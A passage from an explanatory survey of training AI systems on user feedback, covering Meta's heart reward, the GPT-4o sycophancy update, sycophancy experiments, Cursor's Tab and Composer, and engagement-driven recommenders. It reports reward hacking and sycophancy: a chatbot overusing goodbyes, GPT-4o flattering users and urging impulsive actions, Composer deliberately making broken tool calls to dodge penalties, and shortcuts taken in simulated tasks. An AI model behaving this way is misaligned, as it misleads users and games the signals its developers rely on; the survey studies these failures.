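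The calculation requires a reliable agreement detector and a way to tell which beliefs are false, since the penalty would otherwise discourage agreeing with users who are right. People often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse a belief by leaving something out. A detector will misjudge some of these cases, and a model trained against it tends to learn to exploit those mistakes. Earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal under best-of-$N$, but Shapira and colleagues have not yet tested their own minimal version in training. Even a perfect version would only return the model to its starting level of sycophancy, which is a serious limitation if Yang and colleagues are right about how high that level is.

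### Meta's heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when Meta tried training a chatbot directly on its users' satisfaction. Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs-up because hearts better predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week.

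They collected a million messages, a tenth of them with hearts, so that the model would have enough examples of this rare reaction to learn from. They then trained a small Llama model as a reward model to predict, from the conversation so far, whether an answer would receive a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, which users seldom reward with a heart.

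The team combined this model with one for helpfulness, trained on annotators' choices between answers, and one for safety. They trained three versions of a larger Llama model that differed only in the weight given to hearts, then randomly assigned users to them, with at least a million prompts per version.

| Version | Weights: helpfulness, safety, hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
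|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million answers to 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million, so its true gain could be close to zero. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user can send many. The gain for the aggressive version is much more certain. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions.

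The last column of the table shows an example of *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward in a way that does not serve the target. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, because people tended to give hearts at the end of conversations they had liked, when the chatbot was saying goodbye. The goodbye did little to cause a good conversation, but the covariance formula does not distinguish signs of a good conversation from causes of one. Both trained versions said "bye" more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The aggressive one overused endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one conversation the user typed gibberish several times, then "ok", and the model answered every message with a goodbye.

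Some of the extra hearts may well have been deserved. Answers became more cheerful without getting longer, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A warmer reply may be better for someone who wants company. Han and colleagues judge the moderate version a healthy balance. They also suggest that future work count hearts only when an answer already scores high on helpfulness. That resembles the threshold in Christakopoulou and colleagues' recommender, which gave no reward for a watched item if it was unlikely to satisfy the viewer.

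### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a similar problem in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT‑4o, then the service's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

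OpenAI later gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including fresher data, a change in how the chatbot used its memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Han and colleagues saw a similar effect at Meta, where giving more weight to hearts left less room for improving helpfulness. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no comparison of the model with and without the thumbs data, so it is uncertain how much that data contributed.

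The company released the update because its standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the standard tests measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, a small number of users received the new version, and the developers compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and how they used the service. A few expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response.

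The A/B test couldn't have detected this problem, because it measured much the same quantity that the training optimised. If a model gets more thumbs-up by becoming more agreeable, a test that counts thumbs-up will record an improvement. Such a test can show that training raised the proxy, but it gives no independent evidence about the target.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results are good. It also planned an opt-in trial phase and more weight for testers' judgement. In its first statement, the company had said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with answers people come to regret, but it will do less about wrong answers they never discover are wrong.

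The company had also seen cases where a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since provided stronger evidence. In tests of 14 models, they found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, without any further training on ratings.

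### Whether satisfied users are better served

Ratings favour agreeable answers, which would matter less if those answers also did people more good. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do when people seek advice about personal conflicts. In the live experiment, each of 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight turns with one of two chatbots. One affirmed the user's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved of those actions.

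On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to come back. Some participants described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

This result does not prove harm, for two reasons. The experiment compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to take neutral answers as approval. Also, only the participants knew the facts of their quarrels, so some who declined to apologise may have been right. The second problem is smaller in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people read written dilemmas and imagined themselves as a character whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. Affirming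 replies had even larger effects on their judgement. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply lowered their opinion of the reply but did not significantly reduce its influence.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) also measured satisfaction, along with the quality of people's work. It compared four versions of the same language model. One was told to put accuracy first, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the one without special instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. About 200 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 used one to get feedback on emails they were writing.

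Users found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but their final emails were not detectably better or worse. Accuracy had little chance to improve the emails, since an email about the wrong pair of headphones seldom depends on a disputed fact. With only about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed a modest difference. Users did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the uninstructed one.

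*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made choices in tasks such as investing, forecasting share prices and dividing money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a sycophantic chatbot, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning than if it opposed it. The chatbot's advice brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed for the study expected such advice to drive these people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery, discount it, and still pick up the useful information.

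A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic did less to bring people's choices together, and users rated it less useful and less enjoyable. In this setting, a reward based on ratings would have pushed the model in the right direction.

The three experiments' results may differ because they compared different levels of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues compared ordinary sycophancy with disapproval, Naveed and Fain compared an ordinary model with more and less sycophantic versions, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary model with a more sycophantic one. Together, the results suggest that ratings rise with agreeableness up to roughly the level of current chatbots, then level off or fall. If so, training on ratings would keep models about as sycophantic as they are now. Conlon and Schwardmann's survey of 102 other models is consistent with this, as it found no trend towards more sycophancy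 over time. The GPT-4o episode is a reason for caution, because users in the A/B test seemed to like a model that the company soon judged too sycophantic.

Ratings of a chatbot's answers can also miss its negative effects outside the conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that people who had used a sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who had used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The sycophantic chatbot came closer than the neutral one to making users feel as understood as the people in their lives did, and this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the effect in the statistical analysis.

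In other cases, users' ratings don't reflect the difference. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), lay raters judged emotional-support answers that a model had written in its default style, as a friend or as a therapist. The answers differed substantially in how often they endorsed the user's view or offered another way to look at it, but their average helpfulness ratings (2.73, 2.87 and 2.78) did not detectably differ. Under the covariance formula, training doesn't change how common a behaviour is if that behaviour is unrelated to the reward, so training on such ratings would make harmful endorsement neither more nor less common.

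People may also act on advice that does little for them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) describes an experiment with eight versions of an advice-giving chatbot and a control group that chatted about hobbies or interests. Participants readily followed the advice, but their well-being did not improve.

### What user ratings are good for

Expert annotators' ratings are the usual alternative to user ratings as a source of reward, but they have faults too. Han and colleagues point out that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, while users have their own goals, circumstances and values. An annotator can check whether an answer about a bereavement is clear and complete but can't tell whether it helped the person who asked. The helpfulness score that fell by 16% in Meta's trial came from a model of annotators' preferences, so part of the fall may reflect disagreement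 between annotators and users about what a good answer is.

Negative ratings are especially valuable. Even after its failed update, OpenAI described the thumbs signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The user may have received broken code, a misreading of the question or an unnecessary refusal, and may be the only person who can tell. But some people press the button because the model correctly told them they were mistaken. A developer can separate these cases by reading a sample of the complaints, while a training procedure that simply avoids thumbs-down will discourage valid corrections as well as errors.

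How hard can a developer safely push on a reward that is only partly right? Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a bound. Suppose that ratings and the target have a correlation of $\rho$ across the behaviour of a trusted starting policy, and rescale both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there. If a new policy earns an average rating of $E$, its improvement on the target is at least

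$$\rho E - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - E^2},$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the old. When $E$ is positive, this guarantees an improvement only if $\chi^2 < E^2/(1-\rho^2)$. Raising the average rating by one standard deviation requires a $\chi^2$ of at least 1. With a correlation of 0.9, the developer can go up to 5.3 before the guarantee runs out, but with a correlation of 0.5 the limit is 1.3, which leaves almost no room for side effects.

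The bound applies only to behaviour that the starting policy already shows, because a correlation measured on that behaviour gives no information about new behaviour. The paper's training method maximises this worst case, and it achieved higher worst-case reward than an earlier method in experiments covering five environments. Using it on a chatbot would require an estimate of $\rho$, which a developer can get only by measuring the target in some other way, at least for a sample of answers.

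## Rewarding the agent when its recommendations are accepted

Some developers reward the agent directly for getting its recommendations accepted. Data on acceptance is far more plentiful than ratings, because most users never rate anything but everyone who receives a recommendation either accepts it or doesn't. Acceptance also seems to be better evidence of what users really think, because people who accept bad advice usually bear the consequences.

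### Cursor Tab

Cursor trains Tab, a model in its code editor, on which suggestions programmers accept and reject. (SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed the editor Grok Build, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.) Tab predicts a programmer's next edit each time they type or move the cursor, and the editor makes the suggested change if they press the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes the training of the model, which handles over 400 million requests a day.

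Wrong suggestions distract programmers, and sometimes the existing code isn't enough to predict what they will do next, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. In 2022, GitHub's Copilot, a similar tool, used a separate filter for this. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor built the decision into the reward instead.

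In the company's simplified illustration, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The expected reward is positive only when the probability of acceptance, $p$, is above 0.25. More generally, rewards of $1-c$ for acceptance and $-c$ for rejection give an expected reward of $p - c$, so a developer can set any threshold $c$.

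| Chance of acceptance | Expected reward if shown | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | Show it |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | Show it |
| 0.2 | −0.05 | Show nothing |

The formula includes the chance that a suggestion is accepted but not how useful it is. Suppose the first suggestion closes a bracket, which saves a second. The third fixes a bug that would take up an hour of the programmer's time, but the fix looks odd and four in five programmers reject it. Showing the bug fix would save 12 minutes on average, yet this reward trains the model to show the bracket and hide the fix. A developer could avoid this by predicting acceptance but rewarding the outcome that follows it.

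Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. Size may roughly indicate how much typing a suggestion saves, but a long suggestion can also be longer than necessary.

The training step is the same as COACH's, except that this reward replaces a trainer's feedback. The calculation is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Nobody programs the value of $p$ into the model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain presume that the model learns to estimate $p$, or at least to estimate whether $p$ exceeds 25%, and what it learns would then be an implicit human model.

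The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). For example, if programmers accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Most of the gain is therefore fewer interruptions. The acceptance rate measures that benefit well, but it is a much weaker measure of whether accepted suggestions have become more useful.

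### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Composer does larger jobs than Tab, editing files and running commands by itself. In each training cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' interactions with the current version and converts their responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model, tests whether it has become worse, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can receive several new versions a day.

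Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of Composer 1.5 in which this training made the model's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes or margins of error. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence than a press of the Tab key, because the programmer has had some time to try it. But the reward probably contained something close to the first two measures, so the test shares some of the weakness of OpenAI's test of its GPT‑4o update.

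The training also produced two kinds of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the instructions Composer uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor's software originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer received a negative reward if it made valid calls and failed the task, but no reward if it made an invalid call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and Jackson and colleagues describe this as deliberate.

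Suppose that success earns +1 and failure −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a proper attempt earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns zero. Training did not include the broken calls, so it never rewarded them. But it made failed attempts less likely, which presumably made broken calls more likely. Tab can also earn zero by showing nothing, which is useful because sometimes it should make no suggestion. Cursor had accidentally given Composer a similar option on tasks that users needed done. The company fixed this by counting broken tool calls as negative examples.

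The second loophole arose because part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Cursor wanted some of these questions, because a model that guesses at an ambiguous request may change the wrong code. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and without a correction the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it. They don't describe the change, but it must have made an edit earn more reward than a question when the request was already clear.

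### When behaviour misreports what people want

In a recommender system, accepting a recommendation means clicking on it, viewing it or replying to it. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), Twitter's ranking algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for at least two minutes. Ranking by such predictions assumes that people's choices show what they want, an assumption economists call *revealed preference*.

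*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might reasonably conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The host means well in both cases, and the paper likewise assumes a platform that is run only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do.

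Kleinberg and colleagues describe each user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. System 2 is reflective and decides whether to visit the platform, but it can end the visit only when system 1 isn't engaged. They treat system 2's preferences as what the person actually wants.

While the user is still interested, each item is worth $v$ on average, and it takes time that would have been worth 1 elsewhere. After each item, the user remains interested with probability $q$. System 1 carries on regardless with probability $m$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". The user wants to see $1/(1-q)$ items on average, but then sees another $m/(1-m)$ before managing to stop. The expected session length $T$ and the user's net benefit $S$ are therefore

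$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{m}{1-m}, \qquad S = \frac{v-1}{1-q} - \frac{m}{1-m}.$$

If $S$ would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. Take $v = 3$ and $q = 0.8$, so that the user wants to see five items:

| Moreishness $m$ | Items seen | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

As the platform makes its content more moreish, sessions get longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement gives the user no net benefit. In this example, that level is $m = 10/11$, where the user sees 15 items and would have been just as well off elsewhere.

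Longer sessions can also mean that the user benefits more. If the platform left $m$ at 0 and instead held the user's interest for longer, with $q = 8/9$, the user would again see nine items, but the benefit would be 18 rather than 6. A platform that records only session length can't distinguish these cases.

If tempting items in this model are also more valuable to the user, increasing $m$ can at first raise both engagement and benefit, though the two eventually diverge. Even without impulsive behaviour, engagement can be a poor measure of benefit, as when someone watches a long series of instructional videos because the platform didn't offer a short one. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

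They suggest using surveys to find out whether a platform is in that position. If changes that lengthen sessions tend to lower users' survey scores, the platform should rely less on engagement. The platform can also ask users how long they had wanted to stay. These checks need far fewer answers than training on surveys does, though the people who answer may still be unrepresentative.

The model optimistically assumes that users know in advance what a visit will be worth on average, so they never do worse than they would by staying away. Users who misjudge this could do much worse. The model also assumes that users' tastes are fixed, so it leaves out recommenders that change what people like.

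### Twitter's ranking and users' stated preferences

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking matched what its users said they wanted. They recruited 806 people in the United States who used the site at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw these posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one on Twitter. The table shows the differences between the engagement-based and newest-first rankings, in standard deviations.

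| Measure | Difference under engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| User wants posts like this (all posts) | +0.06 |
| User wants posts like this (political posts) | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger (all posts) | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger (political posts) | +0.75 |
| Author expresses hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |

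Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking. A developer who judged the ranking by use would have chosen it confidently, although users only slightly preferred its posts overall and liked its political posts less. Both sets of posts came largely from accounts that people follow or from an algorithm's additions to them, so following angry accounts can't fully explain the difference.

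The overall figure is still positive, so engagement gave some information about what people wanted. The mismatch between the two was clearest in politics, where readers can reply to a post because they dislike it.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a ranking by stated preference, using each person's ten most wanted posts from the twenty or so in the survey. These posts were less angry and less partisan than those the engagement-based ranking had chosen, but almost entirely because people had turned down posts from the other political side and posts hostile to their own. Hostility towards opponents was about as common as in the engagement-based ranking. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted posts in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell greatly, and people did not get more posts from their own side.

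What people say they want is thus another imperfect proxy. The simulation also had only about twenty posts to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had already picked half of them for engagement. With a larger pool, people might have chosen civil posts from the other side. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and each session captured a single moment. The study is good evidence that engagement and stated preference can differ on a real platform, but the exact differences were measured for one algorithm in one month.

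### Whether real users limit reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues, who train on real behaviour, accept that a model in live use has more ways to cheat, because it can exploit every step from data collection to reward. But they argue that cheating is also harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while real users are trying to get something done and will object if it isn't, which alerts developers to each attempted hack as a bug report would.

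Cursor's own simulations provide some support for training on real requests. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which the company removes a feature from a working program and rewards the model for rebuilding it. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out from it what the deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled a program file to reconstruct the interface it needed. These shortcuts were possible because the code had already been written and then deleted. When a programmer asks for a new feature, there is no earlier version to recover, so training on real requests removes this kind of cheating.

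A live reward also reflects the effects of the agent's actions. Meta's reward model gave high scores even to goodbyes that users had no reason to like. If Meta had trained directly on live hearts, a goodbye in the middle of a conversation would have earned a reward only when the user pressed the heart. Frequent updates also help, because a fixed reward model keeps its mistakes while the policy moves towards them, but users react afresh to each version. Jackson and colleagues add that training on data from older versions would make the model more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

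They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition. That is true, but the reward may not capture what users want. Users' objections also didn't reveal either of Composer's two failures. When a tool call broke, the software discarded the example, along with any complaint the user might have made. Staff caught the problem with clarifying questions by tracking how often the model edited code. Monitoring tools also caught the cheating in simulation.

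A flaw lowers the reward only if users notice it before the software calculates the reward. Suppose an agent can write a function in two ways. The short version has a security flaw, and programmers accept it 90% of the time. The careful version is longer, and they accept it 70% of the time. Under Tab's simple reward, the flawed version earns 0.65 and the careful one 0.45. If a programmer who would have accepted the flawed version instead finds the flaw in time with probability $d$ and rejects it, the acceptance rate of that version falls to $0.9(1-d)$. The careful version then earns more only if $d$ is above about 22%.

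Real users therefore limit hacking to the extent that they find faults quickly. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. In that time a user can discover that a program crashes, but often not that it has a security flaw. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before the user returns, which they think will make feedback rarer but clearer because the user will judge a finished result. That should expose more crashes and missing features, but it will help less with flaws the user has no reason to look for.

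The OneRec Team (2025) at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with 400 million daily users, makes a similar claim. Its *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* describes replacing a reward model with rewards computed from viewers' behaviour. The team writes in one place that this avoids reward hacking and in another, more cautiously, that it reduces the risk. Removing the reward model does prevent the policy from exploiting that model's errors.

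But raw viewing time is easy to exploit too, because a recommender can raise it by choosing longer videos. The team therefore compared each view with the same person's earlier views of videos of similar length. If someone watches for longer than they watched 90% of those videos, the view scores 0.9. The top quarter of scores in each training batch earn +1, videos that the viewer marks "dislike" earn −1, and everything else counts as 0. The need for this correction shows that a recommender can exploit a reward based on behaviour even when every viewer is real.

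The team also compared the two kinds of reward on live users. These are the changes on the main Kuaishou app relative to the previous system:

| Measure | Reward model | Viewers' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% |

The reward model combined several objectives, while the behavioural reward depended mainly on viewing time, and the team says this difference explains the pattern. Training on each reward tended to raise what that reward measured. The test didn't separately measure what viewers wanted, so it doesn't show which reward the policy hacked less.

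Viewers may be able to correct such a system by refusing what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, examines what this would require, using a model similar to Kleinberg and colleagues'. In the model, a user's reflective system 2 decides whether to start an item, and their impulsive system 1 decides how long to stay. Suppose a tempting video holds a user for 10 minutes on average and a more valuable one for 4. An algorithm that maximises viewing time will switch to the valuable videos only if the user starts fewer than 40% of the tempting ones, since $0.4 \times 10 = 4$.

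A user who refuses a tempting video gives up the enjoyment of watching it now, and the better recommendations come only later. Shirali proves that refusing is worthwhile for users who look far enough ahead, while more short-sighted users end up adapting to the algorithm's objective. How far ahead they must look also depends on the other users, because the algorithm has to infer each user's type. The task becomes much easier if users can signal dislike with a little effort, such as an extra click. The result is theoretical and assumes an algorithm that responds optimally, but it identifies people who keep accepting what they would rather not see as a group whose actual behaviour is a poor safeguard.

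Even a careful viewer cannot detect some failures. In a further test, the OneRec Team sent all requests from 1% of traffic to the new system. On the main app, likes rose by 15% and comments by 29% compared with the old system, but views of "cold-start" videos, which have little or no viewing history, fell by 45%. On the lighter version of the app, those views fell by 37%. The reward may not be the only cause, because the new system also had a different architecture. Viewers seemed to enjoy their feeds, and they could not dislike videos they were never shown. The team found the drop only by comparing total views of cold-start videos in the test group with those under the old system.

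## Planning with a model of the person's trust and compliance

A developer who distrusts both ratings and acceptance can reward the results of what the person does, such as the skill a student gains or the time a driver saves. The agent then gets no reward for persuading people to accept useless suggestions. But the person may still refuse a recommendation, so the best one depends on how that person will respond. Many researchers therefore give the agent an explicit model of the person to plan with.

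### The best action and the best advice

*Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (McLaughlin and Sinchaisri) models the person with two functions. The *baseline policy* $\pi^0$ gives the probability that the person would take each action without advice. The compliance function $\psi$ gives the probability that the person follows a recommendation, which can depend on past events and on what the person was about to do. The agent can recommend any action or give no advice. A person who refuses a recommendation does what they had planned.

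For a single decision, let $Q(a)$ be the expected result of action $a$, and let $A^0$ be the action the person had planned. The best recommendation $a^\dagger$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{A^0 \sim \pi^0}\left[\psi(a^\dagger \mid A^0)\,Q(a^\dagger) + \big(1-\psi(a^\dagger \mid A^0)\big)\,Q(A^0)\right].$$

Suppose the study assistant now earns reward for the skill points its student gains. A session the student refuses still adds nothing, so $Q(A^0) = 0$.

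| Recommended session | Skill points if done | Probability that the student accepts | Expected skill points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Medium | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Hard | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The medium session is the best one to recommend, even though the hard session is the best one to do. The new reward is a clear improvement because rewarding acceptance would have led the assistant to recommend the easy session.

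The answer also depends on what students do when they refuse. If they read a textbook instead and gain 2 points, recommending the medium session yields $2.4 + 0.2 \times 2 = 2.8$ points and recommending the hard one yields $2.0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 3.0$. The assistant should then recommend the hard session, because students who refuse it still gain points from the textbook. If the textbook were worth more than 4 points, the assistant should give no advice.

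McLaughlin and Sinchaisri state their result for people who are at least as likely to follow better advice as worse advice. Under that assumption, the best action also has the highest compliance, so the agent can recommend it. The best recommendation differs from the best action only when good advice is harder to follow, as it is for this student. The formula for a single decision holds in both cases.

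The framework also assumes that advice affects the world only through what the person does. This lets a developer estimate the baseline policy from periods without advice and the compliance function from periods with it, then predict how a new advice policy would perform before trying it on anyone. But it also means that the reward doesn't depend on the advice itself. If a health app frightens someone with a recommendation that they refuse, the reward doesn't include that harm. Honest and misleading advice also receive the same reward if they lead to the same action.

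### When to give no advice

Constant advice can be annoying, and people who are doing well may not need it. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) subtract a fixed penalty $\beta$ from the reward each time the agent advises. They prove that the agent then advises only when doing so now and continuing optimally is worth at least $\beta$ more than giving no advice for the rest of the task. A developer can raise $\beta$ to find the moments when advice matters most.

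Experiments suggest that people can make more accurate decisions when an agent sometimes withholds its recommendation. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* describes work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which an agent chose between a full recommendation, a partial explanation and no answer. It took into account the person's skill, how much they enjoy thinking problems through, and the AI model's confidence. In two online experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people chose exercise prescriptions for fictitious patients. Those whose agent had learned to maximise accuracy made significantly more accurate decisions than those who always received a recommendation with an explanation.

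Advice can also affect how well people manage later without it. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri analysed experiments in which 490 people planned charging stops for a simulated electric car. Some received precise advice, such as "charge 45%", and others received broad advice, such as "charge for this stretch of road and the next". While the advice lasted, 82% of choices with precise advice came within five minutes of the best possible result, compared with 51% for broad advice. After the advice stopped and the traffic changed, the figures were 47% and 61%. An agent that earns reward only while it is advising would choose precise advice and leave people less able to manage alone. The direction of this result is more reliable than its size, because the paper also reports the same overall shortfall, 223 minutes, for precise advice and no advice.

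### Plans that people follow only in part

A refusal can do more damage when one piece of advice depends on the next. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a person who follows a recommendation with probability $\theta$ and otherwise does what they usually do:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ is the recommended policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the person's usual one, and $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ the mixture that results.

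Imagine a doctor whose usual treatment is worth 10 points. A new drug with the right follow-up is worth 11, but with the doctor's usual follow-up it is worth −10. The algorithm recommends the drug and then the right follow-up, and the doctor takes each piece of advice with probability $\theta$. The expected result is

$$10(1-\theta) + \theta\,[11\theta - 10(1-\theta)] = 10 - 20\theta + 21\theta^2.$$

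A doctor who follows 90% of the advice gets 9.0 points on average, which is worse than having no algorithm. The advice helps only if the adherence rate $\theta$ is above about 95%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any $\theta$ strictly between 0 and 1, the loss can be arbitrarily large, depending on the problem.

To avoid this, the agent has to include later refusals when it calculates what a recommendation is worth. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri's formula leaves them out, because its $Q$ is calculated as if every choice from the next step on will be the best possible one. An agent using it would therefore recommend the drug to a doctor who was likely to get the follow-up wrong. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's method includes later refusals. With the correct $\theta$ and baseline policy, its advice never does worse than the baseline, because the agent can always recommend what the person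 would have done anyway.

They also simulated the maintenance of a machine that wears out. Advice planned as if workers would always follow it lost up to 13.3% of the achievable return when the workers' own habit was never to repair anything, and at most 4.0% when they already repaired broken machines. For workers who never made repairs on their own, this advice was still optimal as long as they followed at least 88% of it.

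A developer rarely knows $\theta$ exactly. If the developer knows only a range for it, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that planning for the lowest value gives the best guaranteed result. A hospital that expects its doctors to follow between 90% and 100% of the advice should plan for 90%, and so recommend the usual treatment. This gives up one point if the doctors follow all of the advice, but protects patients if they don't.

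Adjusting advice to likely refusals has worked in practice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a field experiment in Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommended a box for each order. The researchers changed recommendations that workers were more than 50% likely to overrule. Refusals fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. Some of the refusals had been sensible, because the algorithm didn't account for items that could be folded or squeezed into a smaller box.

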